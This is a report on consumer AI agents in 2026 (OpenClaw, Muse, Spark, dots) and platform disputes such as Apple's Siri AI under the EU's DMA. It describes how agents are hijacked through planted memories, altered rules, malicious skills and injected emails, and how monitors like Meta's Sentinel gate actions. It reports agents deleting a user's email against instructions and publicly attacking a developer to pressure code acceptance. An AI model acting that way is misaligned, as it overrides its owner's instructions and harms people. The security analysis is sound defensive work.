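*Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested how OpenClaw behaves under attack, which counts of flaws do not show. The researchers set up the agent on a Mac mini with working Gmail and Stripe accounts. They tried to produce 12 harmful outcomes with four models, such as leaking financial data, issuing unauthorised refunds and destroying files. They counted an attempt as successful only if the harm really happened and the agent had not stopped to ask.

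Before any tampering, the attempts succeeded 24.6% of the time on average, ranging from 10.0% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 36.7% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers then altered what the agent kept between sessions by planting a false memory (for instance, that certain refunds were routine), changing the agent's rules, or installing a malicious skill. The average success rate rose to between 64% and 74%, depending on the method.

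The experiment favours the attacker. Its tests of malicious skills assume that the owner has already installed them. The models are also several generations old, and newer ones resist injection much better. A stronger model helps less against hostile code, however, because the code can run without going through the model. The best defence the researchers tried was a safety checklist that the agent used before acting, but malicious skills still succeeded 63.8% of the time.

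The researchers also told the agent to protect its memory and wait for the owner's approval before changing it. This cut successful tampering from 87% to 5%, but it also blocked nearly all legitimate updates, so the agent stopped learning. Large firms face a milder version of this tradeoff when they decide how much an assistant may remember.

### Summer Yue's inbox

OpenClaw's best-known accident involved no attacker. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on making AI systems do what people intend as a director of alignment at Meta, said her agent had deleted email against her instructions. *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* (2026) cites a Business Insider headline that quotes her as saying, "I had to run to my Mac mini." Later accounts differ on whether the agent deleted part or all of her inbox, so the case is poor evidence of how much damage such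 an agent does.

The Yue incident is better evidence about instructions as a safety measure. An instruction to ask first is just more text in the model's input, and the model may fail to follow it. Wang and colleagues tested similar instructions by adding rules such as "confirm before acting on external systems" to the agent's files. With no tampering, the rules cut harmful actions by the agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 26.7% to 13.3%. A mailbox connection that could read but not delete would have protected Yue's email whatever the model did.

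Willison described another incident that month, in which an agent publicly attacked an open-source developer's reputation to pressure them into accepting its code. The developer had never installed the program, so they had no settings to change or permissions to revoke.

### How many people used it

OpenClaw's popularity is easy to exaggerate because the largest numbers count GitHub stars, which users give to projects much as they might bookmark a page. OpenClaw had 117,532 stars on 30 January, about 247,000 by early March and, according to ClawBeat's *Why Everyone Stopped Talking About OpenClaw?* (2026), more than 390,000 by October. People rarely remove a star when they lose interest, so the total is a poor measure of current use. New stars, a better sign of momentum, fell from about 5,900 a day in February and March to about 800 a week in late August, according to Huxiu.

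Downloads are a closer measure of use, but they count the same people repeatedly. According to Huxiu, weekly downloads from npm, the main distribution service for programs of this type, peaked at over 1.5 million in mid-March. By the end of August they had fallen back to their level before the boom. ClawBeat's *Peter Steinberger Almost Deleted OpenClaw. Then 4.7 Million People Downloaded It* (2026) reports 4.7 million downloads in a single week, although its headline refers to people. Automated systems also download packages, and someone who installed every stable version released in the first half of the year would have downloaded OpenClaw about three times a week.

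Wang and colleagues cite more than 220,000 OpenClaw installations in early 2026. Internet scans cannot confirm this figure because they miss every agent running safely behind a home router and count abandoned servers that still respond. Nobody has published a reliable number of active users. A reasonable guess is that at most a few hundred thousand people, many of them programmers, were running OpenClaw at its height. That is large for a volunteer project but small by the standards of a company like Apple or Google.

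### Employers, governments and model suppliers

Employers including Meta imposed some limits that OpenClaw's developers had not, barring it from work machines. An employee's agent could read whatever the employee could, and SecurityScorecard compared installing one to hiring someone and giving them access to everything on the computer. A ban protects the company's data, but staff can still run OpenClaw at home, where the mailbox it reads may contain messages from work contacts.

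In March 2026 the Chinese government restricted the use of OpenClaw by state agencies, state-owned companies and banks, citing risks that included leaks and unauthorised deletion of data. At the same time, several local governments were offering support to businesses built around OpenClaw. The two policies are compatible, since a government can promote an industry while limiting where its software is used.

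Anthropic had a different kind of power over OpenClaw, because many users had chosen Claude as their agent's model. Claude subscribers pay a flat monthly fee for a usage allowance, and Anthropic stopped them from applying it to OpenClaw. They could still use Claude there by paying for each request. Huxiu says this doubled their costs, and it blames the restriction for OpenClaw's loss of core users. Steinberger admitted that tuning OpenClaw so closely to Anthropic's models had been a strategic mistake.

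Cost and capacity explain that restriction much better than security does. An agent that works all night can use far more computing power than a person typing questions, and a flat fee does not cover it. Charging per request would have done little to address a security concern, because the agent kept the same model and the same access to the user's files. Anthropic also sells agents, so it had a commercial reason to make a competitor more expensive. Huxiu lists Claude subscriptions among the ways to connect version 2.0, which suggests that the terms changed.

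Price may have deterred ordinary users more than any ban did. ClawBeat's October article, a summary of someone else's essay, mentions the monthly bills of people whose agents called a model continuously, often for jobs that a simple script could have done. It also attributes the decline in interest to unstable updates and security problems. By then OpenClaw had several rivals, and Huxiu reports that one, Hermes Agent, was gaining stars more than ten times as fast as OpenClaw.

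### The case for OpenClaw

OpenClaw's defenders value the control it gives users. All Things Open, a site about open-source software, attributes OpenClaw's appeal partly to developers' distrust of AI products that require them to hand their data to a company's platform. OpenClaw users keep the agent's memory on their own disks, can read the code and can change the model. But unless the model also runs on the user's machine, every document the agent reads goes to a supplier such as Anthropic or OpenAI. A malicious skill can also copy private data from the user's own computer.

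Public code also lets outsiders find and report flaws. In *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) examined 358 security reports on the project's GitHub page and judged 180 of them to describe real concerns. OpenClaw's maintainers had closed 137 of these when the data were collected. Closing a report does not always mean the flaw was fixed, but customers of large firms usually cannot see even whether a report has been closed. The researchers also gathered 543 pieces of advice from users on Reddit, such as running the agent on a separate machine, giving it its own accounts and requiring approval for risky actions. Many of these are restrictions that experienced users worked out for themselves and that large firms build in.

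Finding flaws in public has a drawback, because people are already using the program. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, thought it was good that hobbyists were using it first, because everyone would learn a lot before businesses tried it. He also told Goldman that the average user might want to avoid it.

Steinberger argues more broadly that a large company could not have released OpenClaw. According to Claw Times, he told the news agency AFP that the idea would not have survived an internal review. He is not a neutral judge, but the restrictions on Operator, Copilot Actions and Siri AI make the claim plausible. OpenClaw showed that many people wanted an agent they could message like a friend, with enough access to finish a job. One user's agent negotiated thousands of dollars off the price of a car while he slept. ClawBeat's *Meta's AI agent Muse draws 500,000 users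 in a week* (2026) reports that Meta later acknowledged OpenClaw's design had influenced Muse, its own personal agent.

The case for letting people experiment with OpenClaw is strongest when they understand the risks. One of its maintainers warned early on that the project was "far too dangerous" for anyone who could not use a command line. For the first months, OpenClaw was hard to install, which kept many of those people from using it. Version 2.0 removed that barrier but left the sandbox optional.

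## Google, Meta and OpenAI answer with personal agents of their own

Between May and September 2026, Google, Meta and OpenAI each launched an agent that works around the clock on an ordinary person's email, calendar and errands. Google released Gemini Spark first, and Meta followed with Muse and OpenAI with agents called dots. They do many of the jobs people had used OpenClaw for, but they run mainly on the companies' servers, need little setup, and ask for approval before many potentially harmful actions.

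### Google's Spark

Google announced Spark on 19 May 2026. Google's *The Gemini app becomes more agentic, delivering proactive, 24/7 help* (2026) suggests using it to check credit card statements for hidden subscription fees or to send parents a daily digest of school deadlines. Users choose whether to turn it on and which apps to connect. Google released Spark to a group of testers that week and to American subscribers to AI Ultra, its most expensive plan, ten days later.

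Gizmodo describes a demonstration in which Spark listed what each guest was bringing to a block party and updated the list whenever a related email arrived. An agent like this reads new email even while its owner is asleep, including email from attackers.

Spark runs on virtual machines in Google's cloud. *Gemini Spark* (2026), a set of notes drawn largely from Google's help pages, describes a remote computer that runs code and a remote browser that stays signed in to websites between sessions. On a desktop computer, Spark uses the user's own Chrome browser instead. On a Mac, it can also open local folders, but only those the user has linked.

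Spark can read, search and draft without asking. It asks for a review before it sends a message, buys something, submits a web form or edits a shared document. However, it can make bulk changes to the user's private to-do list without confirmation. A mistake there could be annoying, but it would not send anything to a stranger.

Spark hands control back to the user for passwords and payments. Since 30 July it has also been able to use passwords saved in Chrome, with permission. Keeping passwords from the model prevents it from revealing them, but if an injection takes over the agent, it can still act in any account where the browser is already signed in. Only the confirmation steps and Google's other checks can then stop it.

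Google's launch announcement says that Spark is "designed to ask you first" before high-stakes actions, but its warnings to users are blunter. According to *Gemini Spark*, Google tells users that its safeguards do not guarantee protection and that the agent may "make purchases or share your data with third parties unexpectedly". It advises against using the agent for sensitive tasks and recommends active supervision. The warnings don't contradict the announcement, since software can fail to work as designed. But it is hard for users to closely supervise an agent whose main attraction is that it works while they do something else.

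Google also lets people connect outside services of their choice, but says it does not monitor or secure them. As with OpenClaw's skills, the user has to decide whether to trust a stranger's software.

### How Muse contains the agent

Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026. It was free from the first day, with subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month for heavier use. People talk to it in its own app or in WhatsApp. Meta's *Introducing Muse* says Muse can send email, book travel, fill in forms and negotiate, and that people need no technical experience to use it.

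Employees had been using Muse since early 2026, according to Sheasha (2026), in *How We Built Safety Into Muse*. Sheasha, a vice president in Meta's AI division, writes that this was the first time the team had given software their inboxes, their calendars and a shell and let it run unattended, and that it "didn't always work out as planned". The team therefore designed the system on the assumption that an attacker might already be influencing the agent. Its protections work in layers:

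1. **A separate machine.** Each user gets a virtual machine in Meta's cloud, with its own browser and storage. Other people's agents cannot reach it, and a mistake there does not damage files on the user's own computer.
2. **A cell inside the machine.** Muse's controlling program, its tools and the user's working files run in a container, which Meta calls a cell. It has its own file system and restricted access to the core of the operating system. A program that gained full administrator rights inside the cell would still have only an ordinary user's rights on the machine around it.
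3. **Checks on the model's input and output.** Outside the cell, separate models and classifiers inspect what goes to Muse's language model and what comes back, looking for threats such as prompt injection.
4. **Hidden credentials.** Passwords and payment details go into secure storage outside the cell. Muse can use them to sign in or pay, but the model never sees them.
5. **Sentinel.** Every interaction with the outside world passes through this separate program, which Muse cannot override. Sentinel allows the action, blocks it or refers it to the user.

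SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026) reports that Sentinel looks for an existing policy that authorises an action and, if it finds none, asks the user. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* reports that users can limit their permission to one task, service, transaction or period of time, and can let Muse read from a service without letting it write.

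In the case of the email that tells an agent to forward the user's tax documents, the classifiers might spot the attack before the model acts on it. If they missed it and the model followed the email's instructions, Muse would find the documents and try to send them. Sentinel would find no policy that covered sending files to this address and would ask the user, who could refuse. The design leaves private data and untrusted content together in the cell and restricts the third part of the lethal trifecta, the ability to send data out.

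That is a sensible place to put the strongest defence, because nobody has found a reliable way to stop a model from being fooled. Sheasha contrasts the design with "an LLM powered agent with root", one with full control of the machine. OpenClaw's default setup is close to this.

But Sentinel can only be as strict as the policies the user has approved. If a user has authorised Muse to answer routine messages from clients, an attacker could pose as a client. Muse might then put private information into a reply that Sentinel allows because it appears to fit the policy. Meta also describes Sentinel as an agent, which suggests that it may rely partly on a model to make decisions. If so, an attacker who could get it to read their text might be able to mislead it too.

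Hiding credentials from Muse has a similar limit. An attacker who takes over Muse cannot copy the user's bank password and use it elsewhere for months, but might still make Muse misuse the account during the attack, because Muse can sign in without seeing the password.

Muse pays through Link, a Stripe payment service that creates a single-use card number, so a dishonest shop cannot charge it again. Link also covers some losses, such as damaged or missing goods. The single-use number does not stop Muse from buying the wrong thing, so Meta also has Muse ask the user before a purchase.

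Meta tested Muse with its own staff, with attacks by other agents and through a private reward programme for outside researchers. On launch day it opened the programme to everyone, offering up to $300,000 for a valid report and up to $130,000 for a prompt injection that affects a single user. Google offered at most $20,000 for breaking its Chrome agent's security boundaries. Large payments give researchers a reason to report a flaw to Meta instead of selling it, but they don't show how many flaws remain.

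### Asking too often and too rarely

Meta's executives told Axios that people can start approving actions reflexively if they are asked about every small one. Muse therefore asks before taking sensitive actions, such as sending email, and proceeds with lower-risk tasks that the user has already authorised.

Anthropic saw the same pattern in Claude Code, whose users approved nearly every request and paid less attention to each one as requests accumulated. Most requests from a working agent are harmless, so a high approval rate is not alarming in itself, but it becomes dangerous if people stop noticing the harmful ones.

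A rough calculation shows how requesting approval less often could make an agent safer. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, 13.6% refused the dangerous command, so about 86% of such commands would have gone through. Suppose an agent requests approval only for actions it classifies as risky, and misses a fifth of the harmful ones. If users were then attentive enough to refuse half of the harmful requests they saw, 60% of harmful actions would go through, 20% without a request and 40% with the user's approval.

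The benefit depends on people paying more attention. If they still refused only 13.6% of harmful requests, about 89% of harmful actions would go through, slightly more than when the agent asked every time. On these assumptions, the two approaches would be equally safe if the refusal rate rose to 17%. That is a modest increase, so Meta's approach is plausible, but it depends heavily on how well Muse separates sensitive actions from routine ones.

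The type of action alone is a poor guide to its risk, as Apple's kitchen timer example showed. Narrow permissions help, because a user can authorise Muse to write to six named friends about one dinner. But they take effort to set up, and many people will probably choose the broadest option to avoid being asked again.

### OpenAI's dots

OpenAI introduced its personal agents, called dots, at its developer conference on 29 September 2026, three weeks after Muse. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe a gradual initial rollout to adult subscribers on the Pro and Business Premium plans. Pro cost at least $100 a month, and Pro subscribers in the European Economic Area (EEA), Switzerland and the UK had to wait. Enterprise customers could try a beta version, which was off by default.

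Keverenge (2026) explains in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* that each dot runs on a separate computer in the cloud, browses the web from there, and can link to over 4,000 apps. It keeps working between conversations and can suggest things unprompted. In one of OpenAI's demonstrations, a dot detects that its user is working through dinner, checks the calendar and suggests two meals for delivery. After the user picks one, the dot shows the order and waits for approval before placing it.

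When a dot does background research on its own initiative, it uses only read-only tools, so it can't delete files or send messages while nobody is watching. Attackers may still be able to steal data through web requests, depending on which pages the background tools can open.

Users can write rules that forbid particular actions or require approval for them, and a screen shows what the dot is doing so that they can redirect it. Users must always do some jobs themselves, such as changing a password. That exception is well chosen, because an attacker who changed a password could lock the owner out before they noticed anything wrong.

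On 28 October, OpenAI began letting American Pro subscribers text their dots. A dot can exchange texts only with its owner. Like OpenClaw's pairing codes, this restriction blocks direct messages from strangers but doesn't stop their words from reaching the agent through a connected mailbox.

On 2 December, OpenAI made dots available to Plus subscribers worldwide and ended the European exclusions, according to its *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. It also turned the feature on by default for Enterprise customers. Plus costs $20 a month, so the lowest price of a dot has fallen by at least 80% in about nine weeks.

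Dots also gained more power over accounts. The Japanese news site oaoage's *dots* (2026) reports that a dot can sign in to websites, with the user's approval, using details saved in 1Password or ChatGPT's own password manager. It can also buy things through ChatGPT Wallet, which asks the user to approve each purchase and is available only to American Plus and Pro subscribers. Approving every purchase could become tiresome for someone who shops often, but for most people purchases are rare enough that they will probably still read the request.

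### Where the safeguards fall short

Muse's cloud machine protects the user's own computer only if Muse stays in the cloud. Meta also offers a Mac app that "lets Muse drive your Mac" (Gruber, 2026, *I'll Wait*). People have to download it from the web because Mac App Store rules generally do not permit apps with such powers. Gruber tried only the iPhone app, which runs in a sandbox. He would not let a stranger use his Mac even while he watched, and he saw no reason to make an exception for any company's agent.

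In the best-known dispute about Muse, the technology columnist Jason Aten claimed that it had read his private messages. Meta denied this and later offered explanations. Aten's account alone is not enough to establish what the software did, and Meta has an obvious interest in denying his claim. A record of the files the app opened would be much better evidence than either side's account. Meta promises users a complete audit trail of what Muse has done, which could help settle such disputes if it covered everything the agent read as well as its actions.

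A dispute of this kind can also arise when every permission works as designed. On a Mac, an app with Full Disk Access can read nearly everything, including mail and messages. A user may grant that access while setting up an assistant without realising that it includes years of private conversations. The company could then truthfully say that the user gave permission, even though the user never meant to share those conversations. Sentinel would not prevent this misunderstanding, because it checks Muse's dealings with the outside world against permissions the user has already given.

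Apple announced tighter controls on 2 October. It said that some developers were using Full Disk Access in ways that could expose people's data without their "full knowledge and understanding", and that the risk would grow as agents became more capable. *Apple Is Going to Further Tighten the Screws on Full Disk Access* (Gruber, 2026) connects the notice with agent apps. Apple did not name any developer in the notice, so it does not confirm Aten's claim.

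These problems matter more for Muse than they did for the first browser agents because of who uses it. Gruber noted on 25 September that Muse had been the most popular iPhone app for a week and that Meta was promoting it heavily on Instagram and Facebook. ClawBeat put the number of Muse users in the first week at 500,000, probably more than ever ran OpenClaw. Altman's argument for releasing an agent with a warning is weak for an audience recruited through Instagram, so Muse's safety depends almost entirely on the protections Meta has built in.

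Meta's policies do not allow it to look inside a user's virtual machine, but David Singleton, a vice president, told Wired that it technically could, SiliconANGLE reports. Meta can also use people's interactions with Muse to train its models unless they opt out, though it says it does not share their conversations with its advertising systems. These promises cover Meta's own conduct and do not protect users from an outsider who tricks the agent.

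### What the companies held back

Each company released its agent in stages, although the stages differed. The table sets the terms at launch beside the latest known position.

| | Spark | Muse | Dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| First users | Testers, then US subscribers to AI Ultra | Anyone in the US, free within a usage limit | Pro and Business Premium subscribers |
| Plans added later | AI Pro, from July | None needed | Plus, from 2 December |
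| Countries | Most countries by mid-July; still not the EEA, Nigeria, Switzerland or the UK in October | US at launch; not yet in Europe on 3 December | Worldwide from 2 December |
| Abilities promised or added after launch | Use of the owner's Chrome browser, added in July; purchases through a new Google payment system, promised in May | Confidential VM, Shop Pay and 1Password, all promised at launch | Texting, added in October; website sign-in with saved passwords and Wallet purchases, available by December |

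Google expanded access to Spark quickly, according to its *What's new for Gemini Spark* (2026). The expansion to other countries began on 17 June. On 14 July Google added several large markets it had first left out, including Australia, Canada, India and Japan, and two days later it opened Spark to American subscribers on the cheaper AI Pro plan. Google's *Introducing Gemini Spark* (2026) reports that Australian subscribers on the cheaper plan got access at the end of that month. In October Google quietly dropped the name, and Spark became a setting called Task in the Gemini app.

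Google also held back Spark's ability to make purchases. Android Authority reported at the launch that Google would add this in the coming months through its Agent Payments Protocol, and that users would still have to approve high-stakes actions. Google was also due to let users text and email Spark over the summer, but *Gemini Spark* found no confirmation from Google by October that either feature had arrived.

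The most important feature missing from Muse at launch was the Confidential VM. The first version stores users' data on machines that Meta could technically open. In the confidential version, only the user would hold the encryption key, so neither Meta's staff nor anyone who broke into its systems could read the data. Meta promised this version for later in 2026 and told Axios that it was aiming for that date.

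Like Apple's Private Cloud Compute, the Confidential VM would do little against prompt injection, because an attacker who controls Muse is already inside the VM. Meta could therefore launch without the confidential version and still have a working defence against hostile emails, but early users had to trust Meta with far more information than they had ever put on Facebook.

Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Takes Dots to ChatGPT Plus Users Worldwide* that dots had reached European consumers by 3 December but Muse had not. Users could still make payments through a dot only in the US.

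### Computing cost or security?

The subscription tiers reflect computing cost more than security. An agent that works all day takes many steps, and at each one the model processes its instructions, the history of the task and whatever it has just read. If that comes to 50,000 tokens a step, a 20-step task would use a million tokens, and Meta's free allowance of 100 million tokens a week would cover about 100 such tasks. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, told Axios that the paid tiers "help us cover" the cost of computing for the heaviest users.

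When Google opened Spark to subscribers on the cheaper Pro plan, it listed the change in its changelog alongside new languages and more document-editing features, without mentioning a security fix or test. This suggests that safety was not the main reason it had limited Spark to Ultra subscribers. Google may have learned something about security from the first seven weeks, and starting with a small group does reduce the damage from an early mistake. But price is a poor way to select safe users, because people who pay the most for a subscription are not necessarily better at recognising an attack.

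Meta was worried enough about attacks to build a separate program to supervise its agent, and then released the agent free to anyone in the US. It too evidently regarded the risk as something to contain through design, and used the paid tiers to recover costs.

OpenAI's terms are harder to interpret. For the first month, using a dot did not count towards eligible subscribers' allowances, an odd choice for a company short of computing power. But limiting dots to expensive plans kept the number of users down while OpenAI learned how much people would use them. The restriction could have served both purposes. OpenAI's December offer, which gives Enterprise customers free use until 13 January, looks like an effort to win customers before billing begins.

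Neither cost nor security explains the European exclusions well. Keverenge reports that Business Premium customers could use dots in every region where ChatGPT operates, including those closed to Pro subscribers. A hostile email is equally dangerous to business and personal customers, and the computing costs the same. The difference in access suggests a legal or regulatory reason, although OpenAI may simply have needed time to prepare the consumer version. Google has kept Spark out of the EEA without explaining why, even though subscribers there pay for the same plans, such as AI Pro at €21.99 a month in Belgium.

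As with the browser agents, security best explains the limits on what the agents may do, such as having to ask before a purchase or leave password changes to the user. The companies kept these limits when they lowered prices and expanded to new countries. OpenAI's December release, for example, made dots available to millions more potential users and let the dots spend money, but still required approval for each purchase.

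### How far OpenClaw caused these launches

None of these companies got the idea of a consumer agent from OpenClaw. OpenAI released Operator in January 2025, ten months before Steinberger's project appeared on GitHub. Google published the security design for its Chrome agent in December 2025, when few people had heard of it. OpenClaw added evidence that people wanted an agent that stayed on, remembered them and answered messages like a friend.

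The case for OpenClaw's influence is strongest at Meta. Sheasha dates the work on Muse to early 2026, and OpenClaw became famous in late January. According to ClawBeat, Meta later acknowledged that OpenClaw's design had influenced Muse. Both products give a model a shell, let it write its own tools, and accept instructions through WhatsApp. OpenClaw clearly affected what Meta built, though Meta could have begun the project for its own reasons, since its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had already made personal AI central to the company's plans.

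OpenAI's dots appeared seven and a half months after the company hired Steinberger to work on personal agents. This is good evidence that OpenAI took OpenClaw seriously and wanted to build something like it. It does not show how much of dots came from Steinberger, because OpenAI had been developing agents for more than a year before the hire.

The evidence about Google is weaker. Gizmodo presented Spark as a move against OpenClaw, but Google's announcement does not mention OpenClaw. Spark came less than four months after OpenClaw's boom, a short time to build such a product from nothing, but Google already had most of the parts, including a Chrome agent and a system for running agents that it had built for programmers. Google could have sped up existing plans in response to OpenClaw, or it could have launched Spark in May because it holds its annual conference then.

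Rivalry among the large firms explains the autumn timing better than OpenClaw does. *Gemini Spark* lists competing products: Grok Bot in August, Muse on 8 September, Microsoft's Autopilot on 25 September, dots on 29 September, and Anthropic's Claude Duet on 21 October. Keverenge called dots OpenAI's answer to Muse, but three weeks is far too short to build such a product, so Muse can have affected only the date or the presentation. OpenClaw probably persuaded some of these companies to start work sooner or to build a different kind of agent, but by September it was fading and they had more reason to worry about one another.

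## Platform owners that restrict other firms' agents

The owner of a phone operating system, a shop or a messaging app can also restrict other firms' agents, and it often cites security as the reason. That claim needs closer checking than in the earlier cases, where Google, Meta and OpenAI limited their own agents, because the excluded agent often belongs to a competitor. Two useful tests are whether the owner applies the same rule to its own agent and whether a narrower measure would have dealt with the danger.

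### Siri AI and the Digital Markets Act

When Apple introduced Siri AI on 8 June 2026, it blamed the assistant's absence from iPhones and iPads in the European Union on the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU competition law for the largest online platforms. Under the law, companies that run these platforms are gatekeepers, and Apple is one for its App Store, Safari browser, and iPhone and iPad operating systems.

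The European Commission enforces the Digital Markets Act (DMA). The Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A* explains that Article 6(7), the part that matters for assistants, requires a gatekeeper to let outside developers use the same operating system features that its own products use, free of charge. A company that breaks the law risks a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, or up to 20% for repeated violations.

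Siri AI searches a person's messages and acts inside their apps. Once Apple gives its own assistant those abilities on European iPhones, it must offer rival assistants, whether ChatGPT, Gemini or a start-up's, equivalent abilities if the user consents. This requirement does not apply if Apple keeps Siri AI off those iPhones.

The Commission has not designated the Mac's operating system, so Apple could offer Siri AI on European Macs without this obligation, and it did. It also kept Siri AI on its Vision headset. Apple Watch owners in the EU lost the assistant because the watch version needs a paired iPhone with Siri AI.

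### The Trusted System Agent

In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), Apple wrote that regulators wanted it to give any AI system "nearly unlimited access" to a device, including the power to read and send messages, make purchases, open files and act in any app. It pointed out that researchers had already hijacked AI systems to steal passwords and photos.

This part of the argument is sound, because a rival assistant with Siri AI's access would have the whole lethal trifecta, and a hostile email could turn it against its owner even if the company behind it was honest. Greg Joswiak, an Apple executive, raised a different danger in an interview with the French site Numerama, which Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads* summarises. Siri AI builds an index of the user's communications so that it can search them by meaning. Apple suggested that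 advertisers would use AI to get at this data if Europe forced Apple to open up access. Guarding against dishonest companies requires different protections from preventing an honest company's assistant from being tricked.

Apple responded to both with the Trusted System Agent, which it described as an intermediary through which other assistants could safely use the same features as Siri AI. The announcement gave no technical details. Presumably a rival assistant would have requested a message or an action through the intermediary, which would have passed the request on, refused it or checked with the user. Meta's Sentinel stands between Muse and the outside world in much the same way, but Apple would have been supervising its competitors' agents.

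Apple proposed to launch Siri AI in the EU and introduce the intermediary gradually over 18 months. The Commission refused. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that this was "not an option" because other assistants would not have had an equal chance of being chosen by iPhone users in the meantime. The Commission wrote that Apple had asked for an exemption but had offered no concrete proposal that complied with the law. Neowin's *EU Commission explains why Siri AI isn't launching in the EU* (2026) reports a similar statement that the Commission made in the week of the announcement.

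Apple called its plan a gradual rollout and the Commission called it an exemption, and both descriptions fit. Rivals would have got access eventually, but until the intermediary was ready, only Siri AI would have had it on European iPhones.

Eighteen months is a long head start in a market where OpenClaw appeared, became famous and began to fade in less than a year. People who had spent those eighteen months getting used to Siri AI would have had little reason to try something else, so the Commission's fear that the exemption would entrench Apple is credible. In its published replies, the Commission says much less about whether it would have accepted the Trusted System Agent if Apple had finished it first. Regnier complained that Apple had been unable to develop solutions that met EU privacy and security standards, which sounds more like an objection to an unfinished product than to the idea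 of an intermediary.

### How much security the law allows

Apple also claimed that the Commission would make it open the iPhone without essential protections. The Commission replied that access would always depend on the user's consent. But consent alone would not stop prompt injection.

Article 6(7) of the law still lets a gatekeeper take "strictly necessary and proportionate measures" to protect the integrity of its system, if it can justify them. The scope of this exception depends on what integrity covers. *Keeping the Gate* (2026), an analysis on the blog of the legal publisher Wolters Kluwer, discusses an earlier decision in which the Commission told Apple how to open the iPhone to other companies' watches and headphones. The Commission argued in that decision that lawmakers had considered cybersecurity and data protection as separate justifications and rejected them. It added that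 a gatekeeper could not pick which outsiders benefited, or turn them away because it did not trust them.

On that reading, Apple could hardly have vetted assistants one by one. Its June complaint about an "extreme interpretation" of the law was overstated but had some basis in what the Commission had written.

Five weeks later the Commission took a softer line with Google. Its decision of 16 July 2026 covers Android, which about 60% of European mobile users have, and where Google had reserved many of the deepest functions for Gemini. According to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, Google must open 11 features to competing assistants. For five of them, Google may insist that an assistant first meets privacy, security and integrity standards:

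- screen automation, in which the assistant operates other apps in a separate virtual window, as a person would
- structured integration, in which it uses actions that apps have chosen to offer, such as sending a message
- system integration, which lets it change the phone's settings
- central access to data that apps store on the phone and have agreed to share
- context-aware intelligence, which draws on things like the screen and the phone's location to make suggestions nobody asked for

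These are roughly the abilities that worried Apple. Google has to publish draft terms for certifying assistants by 1 February 2027 and start taking applications on 1 May. Each assessment must take no more than four weeks. Independent bodies will certify assistants alongside Google. Among other conditions, an assistant has to be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks". If Google has consistent evidence that a certified assistant can seriously harm users, it may suspend that assistant's access to the five features.

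Wolters Kluwer's analysis criticizes this arrangement because the conditions are hard to test objectively and the five features are the ones a rival most needs to match Gemini. Google will therefore have a lot of influence over whether its own competitors are judged good enough. According to the analysis, the more likely explanation for the change is that the Commission sees AI agents as riskier than headphones. If so, the Commission has accepted much of Apple's security argument while still rejecting the head start Apple asked for.

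The decision also weakens the Commission's position on timing. Google has until 1 August 2027 to open most of the features, and until August 2028 to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once. Until then, Gemini keeps its advantages, and people who prefer another assistant will wait more than a year for it to catch up. The European Commission (2026) points out that Google has had to comply with the DMA since March 2024 and that the decision only clarifies how, so the delay is not a legal exemption. Still, Apple could fairly ask why it could not have its own 18 months. The best answer is that Google's deadlines are binding and apply to features already on people's phones, whereas Apple wanted agreement in advance to launch a new feature without competition.

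### Apple's security case against its commercial interest

Certification was a narrower measure, and it was available by July at the latest. It would not make any assistant immune to prompt injection, but Siri AI is not immune either. A fair scheme would put the platform owner's assistant through the same tests as everyone else's.

Apple could also have released only part of Siri AI in the EU. Its own list of what Europeans would miss includes writing tools, a Siri mode in the camera and an app for returning to old conversations. Giving rivals the access they need to build equivalents of these would be far less dangerous than giving them an index of someone's messages. mobiFlip's *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* (2026), on a German technology site, similarly objects that Apple could have launched without certain extras, as Google does with Gemini. The parts may be hard to separate because they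 are all part of one rebuilt assistant, but withholding everything also put the most pressure on the Commission.

Mac users can install other companies' assistants and give them very broad access, yet Apple still offers Siri AI on the Mac, including in Europe. Pixel Envy thought this made Apple's security argument a little less convincing. Apple has a partial defence, since Macs have always been more open than iPhones and many people keep more private information on their phones. Even so, Apple evidently considers the risk from rival assistants tolerable on the Mac, where the law does not require it to give them the same privileges as Siri.

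Apple's commercial interest was clear well before Siri AI. In its September 2025 response to a consultation on the DMA, Apple (2025) asked the EU to repeal the law. Failing that, it wanted an independent agency to enforce the rules, with cybersecurity and data protection authorities involved in decisions that touched their fields. The last request is reasonable for a company worried about security, but repeal goes much further than any danger from AI assistants could justify.

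Some observers suspect that Apple was not ready. A mobiFlip article speculates that Apple blamed the EU while it finished the software, and notes that many languages were missing from the test version. Language cannot be the main reason, because Ireland is also excluded even though English is widely spoken there, and people in the EU can use Siri AI on a Mac.

Apple had a real security problem with opening Siri AI's powers to anyone who asked, and the Commission later acknowledged a similar problem on Android. But security doesn't explain well why Apple asked to launch first. An attacker's email would be no more dangerous to a well-designed rival in month one than in month 18, so if the protection came from the intermediary, Apple could have waited until the intermediary was ready and launched all the assistants together.

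Relations between Apple and the EU have improved since the summer. In June Apple's Craig Federighi accused the regulators of refusing "to engage constructively", and ABC News ran the headline *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026). Three weeks later Tim Cook held a video call with Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, but neither side announced an agreement (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks*). In early October *Siri AI* (Amprazis, 2026) relayed an account by Bloomberg's Mark Gurman of how Apple was pressuring the EU. A week later Apple's small print had a new sentence about working constructively with the EU to find a way forward, which mobiFlip's *Apple äußert sich zu Siri AI in der EU* (2026) highlighted as a hopeful sign.

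On 2 November, Siri AI was still missing from European iPhones. According to mobiFlip, the journalist Malte Kirchner heard at an Apple event that the outlook was more optimistic than the small print suggested. mobiFlip's writer guesses that it will launch in spring 2027.

### Full Disk Access on the Mac

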